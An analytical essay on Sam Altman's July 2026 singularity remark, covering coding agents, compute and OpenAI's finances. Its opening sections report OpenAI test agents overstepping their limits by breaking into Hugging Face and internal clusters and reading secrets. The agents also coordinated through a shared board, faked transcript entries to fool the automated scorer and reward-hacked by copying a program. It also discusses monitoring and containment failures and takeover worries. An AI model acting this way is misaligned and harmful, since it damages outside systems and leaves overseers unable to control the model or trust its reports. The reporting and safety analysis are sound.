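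OpenAI also said the agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used someone's account at an unnamed company to store files. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted that figure.

This timeline makes OpenAI's claim in the July statement that its security team discovered the activity internally look questionable. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected that intrusion to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

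*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the changes the company made. OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

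### Whether Altman had the break-in in mind

The timing suggests a link between Altman's claim and the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing confirms one. The episode page, Morse's *How to Start a Startup* (2026), gives a release date but no recording date. If Altman spoke to the host, Ti Morse, before 20 July, nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its models had carried out the attack, but he did know if they spoke in the following days.

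Press coverage linked Altman's claim to the break-in. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was "easy to see why he might have a point" and immediately turned to the break-in, and a commentary in Asia Times also mentioned the claim alongside OpenAI's disclosure "days earlier". Neither piece quotes Altman referring to Hugging Face. Musk came closer than Altman to making the argument himself, since he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the incident.

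### What the break-in proves

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox and human control would be part of a singularity. But the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, he said, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were still working on a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, had a similar impression, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

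The August evidence supports Jackson on self-sustenance. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack collapsed when their processes ended. But shutting everything down took longer than Jackson could have known when his comments appeared on 27 July. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with that family of models, yet it found another version still running on 29 July.

His point about goals is harder to defend in full. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to do whatever might help the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others agreed to experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. The agents invented these intermediate goals themselves, but all of them served the final goal of getting a passing score, which came from the test.

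Jackson's criteria also differ from the older definitions of Good and Vinge, which did not require a machine with its own goals. A perfectly obedient system could start an intelligence explosion if somebody told it to design a better system, while a computer worm can keep itself running for years without any intelligence. The break-in is evidence about whether people can control AI agents, but it provides little evidence about whether AI has begun to improve itself.

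Gary Marcus objected that a human had launched the test with the safeguards lowered. OpenAI had said so from the start, and its later experiments largely support his objection. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

Still, the filters OpenAI switched off were meant to stop the models from hacking on request, and nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw. The behaviour also occurred without a hacking assignment. On 8 May an agent tried to get around the internet block when its task was to fill in a spreadsheet. A hundredfold reduction is also not very reassuring when tens of thousands of agents run at once and can share what they find. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging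 Face after one agent found a way in and another posted it on the board.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, called the affair a failure of security governance. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is good evidence for that, and so is the fact that OpenAI already had monitors for its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the only source for this part is the company's own account, although that account is hardly self-serving.

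But governance explains why nobody stopped the agents, not why they attacked. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. As that training went on, agents tried to probe forbidden parts of the system more often. The agents' reasoning also shows that they registered the limits of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in anyway, though a few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner.

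*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the company still thought its problem was "mostly prosaic". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI's report has a chapter on alignment. But the post is right that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, though OpenAI included some of it in the accompanying blog post.

Others took the break-in as a sign that control over AI is already weakening. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it on 23 July when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order large developers to shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, their draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the break-in was an example rather than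 the reason for the bill. The bill's incident-reporting requirement also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, where this attack began.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew the strongest conclusion. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited its own tests. Compared with that, Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She cited the number of agents, their cooperation, their ambitious aims and their efforts to falsify records. Around 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and that such an operation could recruit later models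 until it controlled the company.

The faked entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents wrote openly that they meant to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to fool people, but the techniques would also work on human reviewers, and the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. They had also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. Cotra's 50 percent expresses how alarmed Cotra was, and no scale exists for checking it.

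The more modest claim, that AI companies can no longer count on containing their agents, has better support. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat. In 1993, Vinge doubted that people could confine minds much faster than their own. OpenAI's staff could still end the agents' processes at any time, but after testing resumed, the agents were at large for eleven days before anyone there did so.

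## What Altman said on 25 July 2026

Altman made the remark in an interview about founding companies. The interviewer, Ti Morse, hosts *Relentless* and mostly talks to people who run hardware businesses. The episodes before and after Altman's were about nuclear reactors and drones. Altman's episode, *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), lasts just under 70 minutes. Its title refers to a course that Altman organised at Stanford in 2014, when he was president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Morse began by asking what had changed most since then.

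Altman's answer was AI. In 茄子's (2026) edited Chinese translation of the interview, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he described a startup about two weeks old that had rebuilt a whole set of office programs so that AI agents could work in them freely. He thought that would have taken a year not long ago. He advised founders to plan for things that are impossible or too expensive now but may be feasible in two to four years. The conversation then turned to coping with crises, OpenAI's need for chips and electricity, and the joint-stock company, which Altman now considers a more important invention than any machine of the Industrial Revolution. By then he had also warned about a few people controlling AI.

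### The remark and its qualifications

A Turkish report, Küstür's *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (2026), puts the start of the singularity passage at about 16 minutes and 46 seconds. Morse had asked what keeps Altman working. Altman replied that a decade ago all this was a distant dream at best. He and his colleagues used to talk about it at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", as ABC News quotes him.

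His memory of those lunches doesn't quite match what he was saying in public. In 2015 he blogged that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2016 he told an interviewer that people had already begun to merge with AI. But he could have taken the danger seriously without expecting it in his lifetime, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Altman and his colleagues did not expect to see superintelligence themselves.

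Altman then said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." The "like" is almost certainly filler, since the second sentence has no hedge.

Altman immediately qualified this, saying that no single moment is the tipping point because progress follows an exponential curve that keeps going. But he thought people were living through a decision period, in which the future could branch in very different directions. In 茄子's summary, this is "another" such period, which would make the present less special than "This is the moment" suggests, though one word in an edited translation is weak evidence.

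He ended by saying, "I think it's going to be incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world," and added that he had been waiting for this his whole life and was excited to work on it. That answers Morse's question. He also said that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing". Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this to mean that Altman is thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

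Altman does not mention AI systems that improve themselves in any of the English quotations from this passage. ABC News added its own explanation that the singularity is the point where AI can do that. Altman supported his claim mostly with what he said about coding agents and computing power. According to Küstür, he meant a gradual process in which AI overtakes people at particular mental tasks, such as programming and scientific research. The claim is easy to accept in that sense, but it is then hard to say when the singularity began, because machines have been overtaking people at particular mental tasks since the first calculators.

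### Whether a smooth curve can have a special moment

The statements "This is the moment" and "no one moment is the tipping point" seem to contradict each other. If AI progress is exponential, the growth curve alone is no reason to single out July 2026, because it looks the same from every point.

Altman relies heavily on such curves. He told Morse that he had learned to trust exponential growth in people, companies and AI models, and that markets had still not fully adjusted to the idea that models will keep improving this way. If he is right, that is a good reason to expect much better models in two years, though it was an equally good reason two years ago.

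Both of his statements can still be true if the curve and the special moment concern different things. A pond can cool at a steady rate and still freeze on a particular night. Altman's "decision period" is also much like Maxwell's singular points, such as the spark that sets a forest alight.

A toy model makes this more exact. Let r stand for how capable AI is, measured from some threshold, and suppose that r rises smoothly from below zero to above it. Let y stand for how concentrated power over AI is. Zero is the present balance, a positive y means that fewer people hold the power, and a negative y means that more people do. One of the simplest equations with the right behaviour is

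dy/dt = r·y − y³

As long as r is negative, y returns to zero after any push. Once r is positive, the balance at zero is unstable, and the smallest push sends y towards one of two new resting points, √r or −√r, depending on the direction of the push. Mathematicians call this change a bifurcation, and it can happen even when r rises at a steady rate.

The model also shows why a decision period would end. If r stays at 1, time is measured in years and y starts at 0.01 after a small push, y is still below 0.03 a year later, so hardly anyone would notice a change. After a little more than five years, it reaches 0.9, close to its resting point of 1. Reversing the outcome would then take a push about ninety times as large as at the start, when just over 0.01 in the opposite direction would have been enough.

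So a smooth exponential is compatible with a decisive period, but it isn't evidence for one. To support that part of his claim, Altman would have to show that the future has several possible lasting outcomes, rather than one that people reach by different routes, and that people will choose between them in these years. He might be able to make that case, perhaps from the way a few companies already control most of the computing power, but neither ABC News nor Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him making it.

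His qualification, like his 2025 essay, is harder to reconcile with the word "singularity" itself. People in a decision period can still influence what happens, so that period has to come before any singularity that ends their control. Altman's remarks fit best with Kurzweil's long transition, in which people can be partway through and still have choices to make.

Altman's forecast of a "hugely positive" result also depends on those choices. If the future can branch, he can't know which branch people will take, so his statement is better read as a hope, or as a promise about what he will work for. ABC News thought he was rebuking critics who worry about AI's effects on society. But his idea of a branching future gives those critics a reason to worry, since the decision matters much only if at least one branch is bad.

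### The genie

Altman also compared AI to a genie. The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, a newsletter article for startup founders, paraphrases the comparison, but its wording may not be accurate. The article's introduction mentions a ten-week-old startup that can outbuild a company that took a decade to reach the same point, whereas in 茄子's translation Altman claimed only that a two-week-old startup had done a year's work.

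According to the newsletter, Altman said that AI is close to granting enormous wishes. The first wishes need to benefit humanity broadly, and the space of possible wishes is vast. The unsettling part comes after the AI grants a wish, when the person who made it is unsure what it has unlocked.

Altman had placed the singularity in the present, but an AI that is only "close" to granting such wishes is still slightly in the future. It would also grant some kinds of wishes much sooner than others. A mathematical proof needs only computation, while a million new homes also need land, building materials and the consent of the neighbours. Altman told Morse that even when ideas are abundant, people still live in a physical world and want things to happen there, which takes energy and robots. In June 2025, he had called intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress" in *The Gentle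 Singularity*.

It isn't clear who would make sure that the first wishes benefit everyone. Altman wants AI to be cheap and available to everyone, which means that hundreds of millions of people make their wishes at the same time, mostly for help with everyday matters such as homework, spreadsheets or a rash. OpenAI could give medical researchers the first use of its strongest models and make everyone else wait. But then the company would be deciding for other people what AI is for, and Altman told Morse he wanted power over AI to be spread widely. The two aims conflict, though he can pursue both to some extent, for instance by reserving part of OpenAI's computing power for research of broad benefit.

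The number of possible wishes makes AI systems hard to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try, so developers test a sample and hope that the system treats the rest in the same way. In the 2025 essay, Altman had pointed out that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. If 500 million people each made ten requests a day and the system misjudged one in a million, it would misjudge 5,000 requests every day.

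### The mathematics example

Altman used mathematics as his example of a wish granted too quickly. The VC Corner writes that a model had solved a decades-old open problem within days. Altman expected most jobs to adapt better than people fear, but made an exception for mathematics, where the new ability had arrived faster than the field could absorb it.

The newsletter does not name the problem. The most likely candidate is the planar unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 21, 2026* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had just disproved it, and that Altman called the result "a kinda big milestone" that gave him "complicated feelings". The genie comparison suggests a similar mix of pride and unease.

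Altman could have meant at least one other result, the solution of a different Erdős problem by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro model. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, on that solution. Brockman said that the mathematician Terence Tao saw signs in it of a new connection between fields. "Decades-old" could describe either problem, so the case for the unit distance problem rests mainly on Altman's public reaction to that result. The larger results of the autumn came too late to be what he meant.

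The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

A natural first attempt is a square grid with a spacing of one unit. Each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points, so the grid has about 2n pairs. If the grid is shrunk until five steps along a row make one unit, each of these points has twelve others at distance 1. Four lie five steps away along a row or column, and eight lie three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6n pairs. Finer grids do better still, and with the best spacing the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

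Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this: for every positive ε, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. To disprove it, the model had to show that for some fixed positive δ, there are arrangements of n points, with n as large as one likes, that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Mathematicians had believed for decades that the grids were essentially the best possible.

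The model was general-purpose, without special training for mathematics. Arul Shankar, a mathematician who looked at its written reasoning, said it had tried ideas from many areas before settling on an approach, and credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Noam Brown of OpenAI noted that less than a year earlier, the best models had been at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

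This was a great achievement, but it illustrates only the milder half of Altman's worry, because a surprising arrangement of points in the plane is unlikely to hurt anyone. Any uncertainty mathematicians had about what the model had unlocked was mainly about their own profession: which problems were still worth years of work, how to train students, and what credit to give for a proof that a machine found.

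A fast method for factoring large numbers would be a better example of a dangerous wish. Mathematicians have wanted one for centuries, and anyone could check that it worked by multiplying the factors. It would also break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. The person who asked for it would get exactly what they wanted, and the harm would come from how other people could use it.

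### The older problem of stating a wish

Most stories about wishes have a different moral. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man wishes for £200. The next day his son dies in an accident at work, and the employer pays the family £200. The father knew what he wanted the money for, but his wish did not exclude this way of getting it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used this story in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to explain the danger of clever machines. He wrote that magic in such tales gives people literally what they ask for rather than what they should have asked for, and he expected learning machines to do the same. AI researchers now treat this as part of the alignment problem.

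Altman's worry about what a wish unlocks is that a genie could satisfy the intention behind it completely and still leave people with consequences no one foresaw. Wiener had a separate worry, that a machine would miss the intention. Better instructions would help with Wiener's problem but do little for Altman's, because a person can't write an exception for something they have never thought of.

Mathematics is an unusually safe subject for requests to a machine, because people can state exactly what they want. Even there, a careless request can go wrong. Suppose someone hoping for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem asks for whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³, but forgets to say that none of them may be zero. The machine can correctly answer 0, 1 and 1. This mistake is harmless because anyone can see it at once. A request to make a company more profitable or a population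 healthier has many more loopholes, and it may take years to find out that a system has used one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "genie" a technical meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he classified advanced AI systems by how they would operate. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate in the world without waiting for further orders.

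In these terms, the model in Altman's mathematics example is an oracle, because it answered a question that somebody posed. Bostrom thought mathematics was a good use even for an untrusted oracle, because a proof can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. The example therefore gives little guidance on what happens when an AI system acts on its own and people can't check the results so easily.

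Coding agents are closer to genies, since they do the job a user gives them. But Altman also told Morse that chatbots and coding agents would give way to a third kind of product, persistent agents that work on their own for long periods, like employees or colleagues. An agent with a standing instruction to keep a company's customers happy would have some of the freedom of a sovereign, although its owner could still shut it down. The genie therefore describes the products OpenAI already sells better than the ones Altman expects it to sell next.

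Bostrom doubted that a genie would be much safer than a sovereign. A genie that followed commands literally would be dangerous, for the reasons Wiener gave, so its makers would want one that worked out what people meant and what they would object to. Such a genie would need to understand human values about as well as a sovereign that people could safely leave to itself.

It is also not enough for an AI to understand what people mean. Bostrom imagined a system that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. It might know that nobody wanted this, but its goal would be to produce smiles, not to do what its makers wished. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this. Their reasoning shows that they understood the limits of the request. They lacked a strong enough reason to respect those limits, so wording the request more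 carefully could not have prevented the attack.

To deal with unforeseen consequences, Bostrom suggested a genie that previews the most important effects of a command and asks for confirmation before acting. He added that a sovereign could offer previews too. This is the most direct answer to Altman's worry, but it works only if the system predicts well and reports honestly, and if people can understand the preview. An honest preview for the unit distance conjecture would have been short. For a new virus treatment or a new financial system, it might run to thousands of pages, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to confirm without reading it all.

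The comparison with a genie also has little to do with the singularity as Good understood it. In many modern stories, a genie will not grant a wish for more wishes. The equivalent request to an AI system is to build a better AI system, and an intelligence explosion would follow if each new system could do the same. A genie that granted every other wish, but never got better at granting them, could transform the world without starting an intelligence explosion. In The VC Corner's account, Altman does not single out the request for a better AI system.

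## Coding agents and computing power as grounds for the claim

Altman gave almost no argument for his claim when he made it. He contrasted the present with the old lunch-table talk and said that progress was following an exponential curve. Anything more substantial has to come from other parts of the interview. He mentioned the two-week-old startup in his first answers, before the remark. According to the timestamps in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), he turned to OpenAI's shortage of compute at 48:13, its coding agent Codex at 52:02 and its video generator Sora at 55:33, all more than half an hour after he said "singularity".

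Reporters and newsletter writers added other grounds for the claim. ABC News cited self-improving AI, the attack on Hugging Face, recent job cuts and the stock market's dependence on AI spending. The VC Corner cited as "the proof" the shrinking gaps between Anthropic's model releases, from 444 days to a matter of weeks. This is weak evidence, because a company can split the same progress into more releases.

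Coding agents and compute are still the best support the interview offers, and Altman probably had them in mind.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. The model only produces text. The program provides a few tools, such as reading a file, changing a file or running a command, and runs whichever one the model selects. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next step.

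Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that customers who press the "back" button pay for delivery twice. The agent finds the code that calculates delivery and writes a short plan. It edits the function that adds the charge, runs the shop's tests and reads the output. If a test fails, the error message usually gives the file and line, so the agent edits the code again and reruns the test. It continues until all the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or money, and then the owner reviews the changes.

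Software suits this method because a computer can check much of the work in seconds. Developers can use the same checks in training by rewarding a model whenever its program passes. But the model may learn to pass the checks without doing what the user wants, as in the exercise where an OpenAI agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate.

Steady improvement can also feel sudden when jobs take many steps. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and fails if the agent makes one mistake it doesn't repair. An agent that makes such a mistake in 3 percent of steps finishes 0.97^100 of its jobs, or about 5 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent it finishes 37 percent, and at 0.1 percent it finishes 90 percent. At some point the agent becomes reliable enough for people to depend on, even if its error rate falls smoothly. The threshold Altman had described to Patrick Collison in April may have been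 of this kind, but a threshold in usefulness doesn't show that the models themselves had begun to improve faster.

### How much faster software work has become

The startup that rebuilt a set of office programs is Altman's most striking example. If it did a year's work in two weeks, it worked 26 times as fast as before. But in 茄子's translation, Altman says he doesn't know the company's name, and the one-year figure is his own guess. Someone who meets as many founders as he does will remember the fastest. A first version that works in a demonstration is also only a small part of an office suite, which has to open millions of old files correctly and protect their contents.

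Altman was less impressed by most other startups. He told Morse that founders tend to use agents for easy wins, typically by building one for a specific line of business, and he was surprised that so few were trying something crazy with them.

OpenAI's February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. OpenAI had entered the coding-agent market well behind Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. According to The VC Corner, the standard advice was to leave the market to the leader, but OpenAI's management asked its staff to catch up and told them why it mattered. Altman now says that most of the best programmers he knows use Codex, though that group presumably includes OpenAI employees.

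Use inside OpenAI has risen even faster. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, values the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. By this measure, use had recently been doubling about once a month. Twelve such doublings would multiply it by 4,096, so the trend can't last long. The measure reflects how much the agents consume, which may differ a lot from how much they achieve. A researcher who runs ten agents overnight and discards nine of the results has used ten times as much computing as a single agent would need to produce one result.

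In October, Altman told Stripe co-founder John Collison about a "crazy moment" when Codex stopped working at OpenAI. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman replied, "Not all the way" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). The story shows that OpenAI's engineers depend on the tool, but an email outage can also stop work in an office.

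### Why OpenAI gave up Sora

OpenAI shut down Sora to free computing power, staff and product work for coding agents. Altman told Morse that there was nothing wrong with Sora but that coding agents mattered more. Podcast Alpha quotes him as saying that Sora "would have been super successful". As a precedent, he cited OpenAI's decision to drop its robotics project when it started work on GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

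Greg Brockman connected the decision to his belief that the debate about how far text models can go was over, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "it is going to go to AGI". If he is right, a separate line of video models is a distraction.

According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said on another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, in July that OpenAI had bought compute on a huge scale and worried in early 2025 that revenue would not keep up. It therefore started consumer and media products that could use the chips if sales were slow. He now finds that absurd, because the industry's revenue rose more steeply than anyone expected. Sora looks like one of those products. If so, OpenAI built it partly because it feared having unused chips, and later closed it for lack of compute.

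The decision is good evidence that Altman believes what he says about coding agents, since OpenAI gave up a product he expected to succeed. But it also shows how tight the supply of chips was, because the company couldn't run both products even though its models had become much more capable.

### From chatbots to persistent agents

The AI products in Altman's three phases differ in how long they work without a new request. A chatbot answers one message, a coding agent works until its job is finished, and the persistent agents he expects next would keep working indefinitely. To do this well, an agent would have to remember what it did last month, notice when something needs doing and judge when to ask a person first.

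The third phase had not begun when Altman described it, so it isn't evidence that the singularity had already begun, but it helps explain why he wants so much compute. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, each taking five seconds of chip time, keeps a chip busy for 50 seconds. An agent that worked all day and night would keep it busy for 86,400 seconds, more than 1,700 times as long. The real ratio would be different because a chip serves many users at once and an agent would often have to wait for other people or programs, but even a tenth of that ratio would exceed the capacity of today's data centres.

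Altman had made a similar point in March. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he said that OpenAI's business would come to look like selling tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Customers would buy intelligence on a meter, like water or electricity. Some models would run constantly in the background, and others might "someday" spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem.

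### Transistors first, then electricity

When Morse asked what would limit OpenAI's expansion, Altman first named transistors, meaning chip manufacturing capacity, and then electricity. He also admitted that OpenAI had "badly undershot" its need for compute, and said he had invested too little because he "got psyched out by the financial markets".

Money alone does not remove these bottlenecks. Altman said that a customer can't tell a supplier to deliver a turbine or a chip by a certain date, because the supplier has other priorities. OpenAI therefore shows its main suppliers what its coming models can do and tries to give them a stake in the result. On *Invest Like the Best*, he recalled that nearly all the cloud, chip and energy companies he first approached told him he was completely crazy. Microsoft was the first to agree, and Oracle later became another important partner.

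The shortage of transistors is partly a shortage of memory. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an Epoch AI study by Li and Bye (2026), found that production of AI hardware depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Even a company with a better processor design may have to wait for this memory.

In March Altman listed turbines, transformers, memory factories and data centres as possible bottlenecks in the supply chain. He said skilled tradespeople would do the most to clear whichever bottleneck arose. That same day, OpenAI announced a training partnership with North America's building trades unions. Altman described gigawatt sites with 10,000 people working on them. Extreme weather had temporarily stopped operations at the one in Abilene, Texas.

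Altman had "no doubt" that people would eventually generate enough electricity. Until then, he was "hoping for a miracle" in how much work a model can do per watt. Past progress gave him some reason for hope. By his estimate, the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, in 16 months or perhaps a little more. That is around 180-fold a year, far more than the tenfold annual drop in his *Three Observations*. Using hard problems probably exaggerates the improvement, because o1 needed a lot of computation to solve them. OpenAI was also designing its own chip for inference (running a trained model), which Altman expected to have in use at scale by the end of the year.

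These gains would have to be very large to offset the computing capacity Altman wants to build. Colossus, the company behind *Invest Like the Best*, mentions a plan to add a gigawatt of capacity every week, a goal Altman announced in 2025. That would be 52 gigawatts a year. AI computing worldwide currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

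### What OpenAI has promised to spend

At the beginning of December 2026 OpenAI had about $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). In July it had planned about $856 billion of compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a presentation it had prepared for a computing deal. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report on the presentation. In February OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though that figure may have covered less.

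The same presentation forecast that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in. Revenue would have to grow by an average of 77 percent a year. At a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, some $100 billion less than the bill for compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI can plan to spend more than it earns because its partners finance much of the construction.

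OpenAI took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). At first, investors easily covered the difference. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each. The total later reached $122 billion, Tom's Hardware reported.

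In April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and revenue, and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, worried about paying for future compute contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. She and Altman responded that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". The investor Gene Munster told Fortune (2026) that nobody knew whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary forecasts or more ambitious stretch targets. He wasn't concerned, but his firm owns a stake in the company. He also said the compute contracts depend on how fast OpenAI grows.

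By the autumn, raising money had become harder for OpenAI. It had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the company wanted $20 billion, already a reduced target, and had to extend the round a month later. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that OpenAI put off its stock-market listing until 2027 and that its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, a rate at which the full $20 billion would last a little over five months.

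Altman thinks he ordered too little compute, while investors hesitate to pay for what he has ordered. Both could be right if customers want more compute at OpenAI's current prices than it can supply, but those prices are too low to cover the cost of the hardware. When Altman said that revenue had grown faster than anyone expected, he was talking about the whole industry, and much of that growth went to Anthropic.

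### How fast the world's compute is growing

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that, across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Doubling has therefore slowed, whereas a mathematical singularity requires doubling times to keep shrinking.

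The capacity to run agents has grown faster than that. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. You's figure is for new chips and Li's are for all chips in use, but their growth rates for raw computing power agree well, as they should if sales have been rising steadily for some time. The capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power because an agent's speed also depends on other things, such as how quickly the hardware moves the model's numbers in and out of memory, and newer chips are much better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Epoch expects growth in this capacity to slow.

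Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Li and Bye calculated that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They warned that construction could delay the hardware's use.

These are very high growth rates for an industry that makes physical things. They show how much computing is available for agents, but not how much useful work the agents will do with it. Li and Bye raise that question when they ask whether there is work for all the agents.

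### The loop, link by link

Coding agents and compute could form a feedback loop. Agents speed up engineering, which produces better models. Better models earn more revenue, which buys chips to train still better models and run more agents. Altman described such loops in his 2025 essay. According to 茄子, he also spoke to Morse about automated infrastructure in which "intelligence can produce more intelligence". This is the closest he came to Good's idea in the interview, but he presented it as a vision of the future.

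Human decisions and experiments limit how much coding agents can speed up research. A project might take ten weeks: four to write code, three to wait for experiments, and three to decide what to try and what the results mean. If agents write the code ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks. If they write it instantly, it takes six, so faster coding alone can speed up the project by a factor of at most about 1.7. For the project to shrink to days, agents would also have to take over the decisions and make do with fewer experiments.

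The revenue link depends on customers, who need time to work out what an agent is good for, change how their staff work and trust it with important tasks. Competition can also lower prices, which passes the benefit of a better model on to customers. OpenAI reportedly missed its revenue targets while its coding models were improving quickly. Altman answered on *Invest Like the Best* that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training, which may be true, but OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026.

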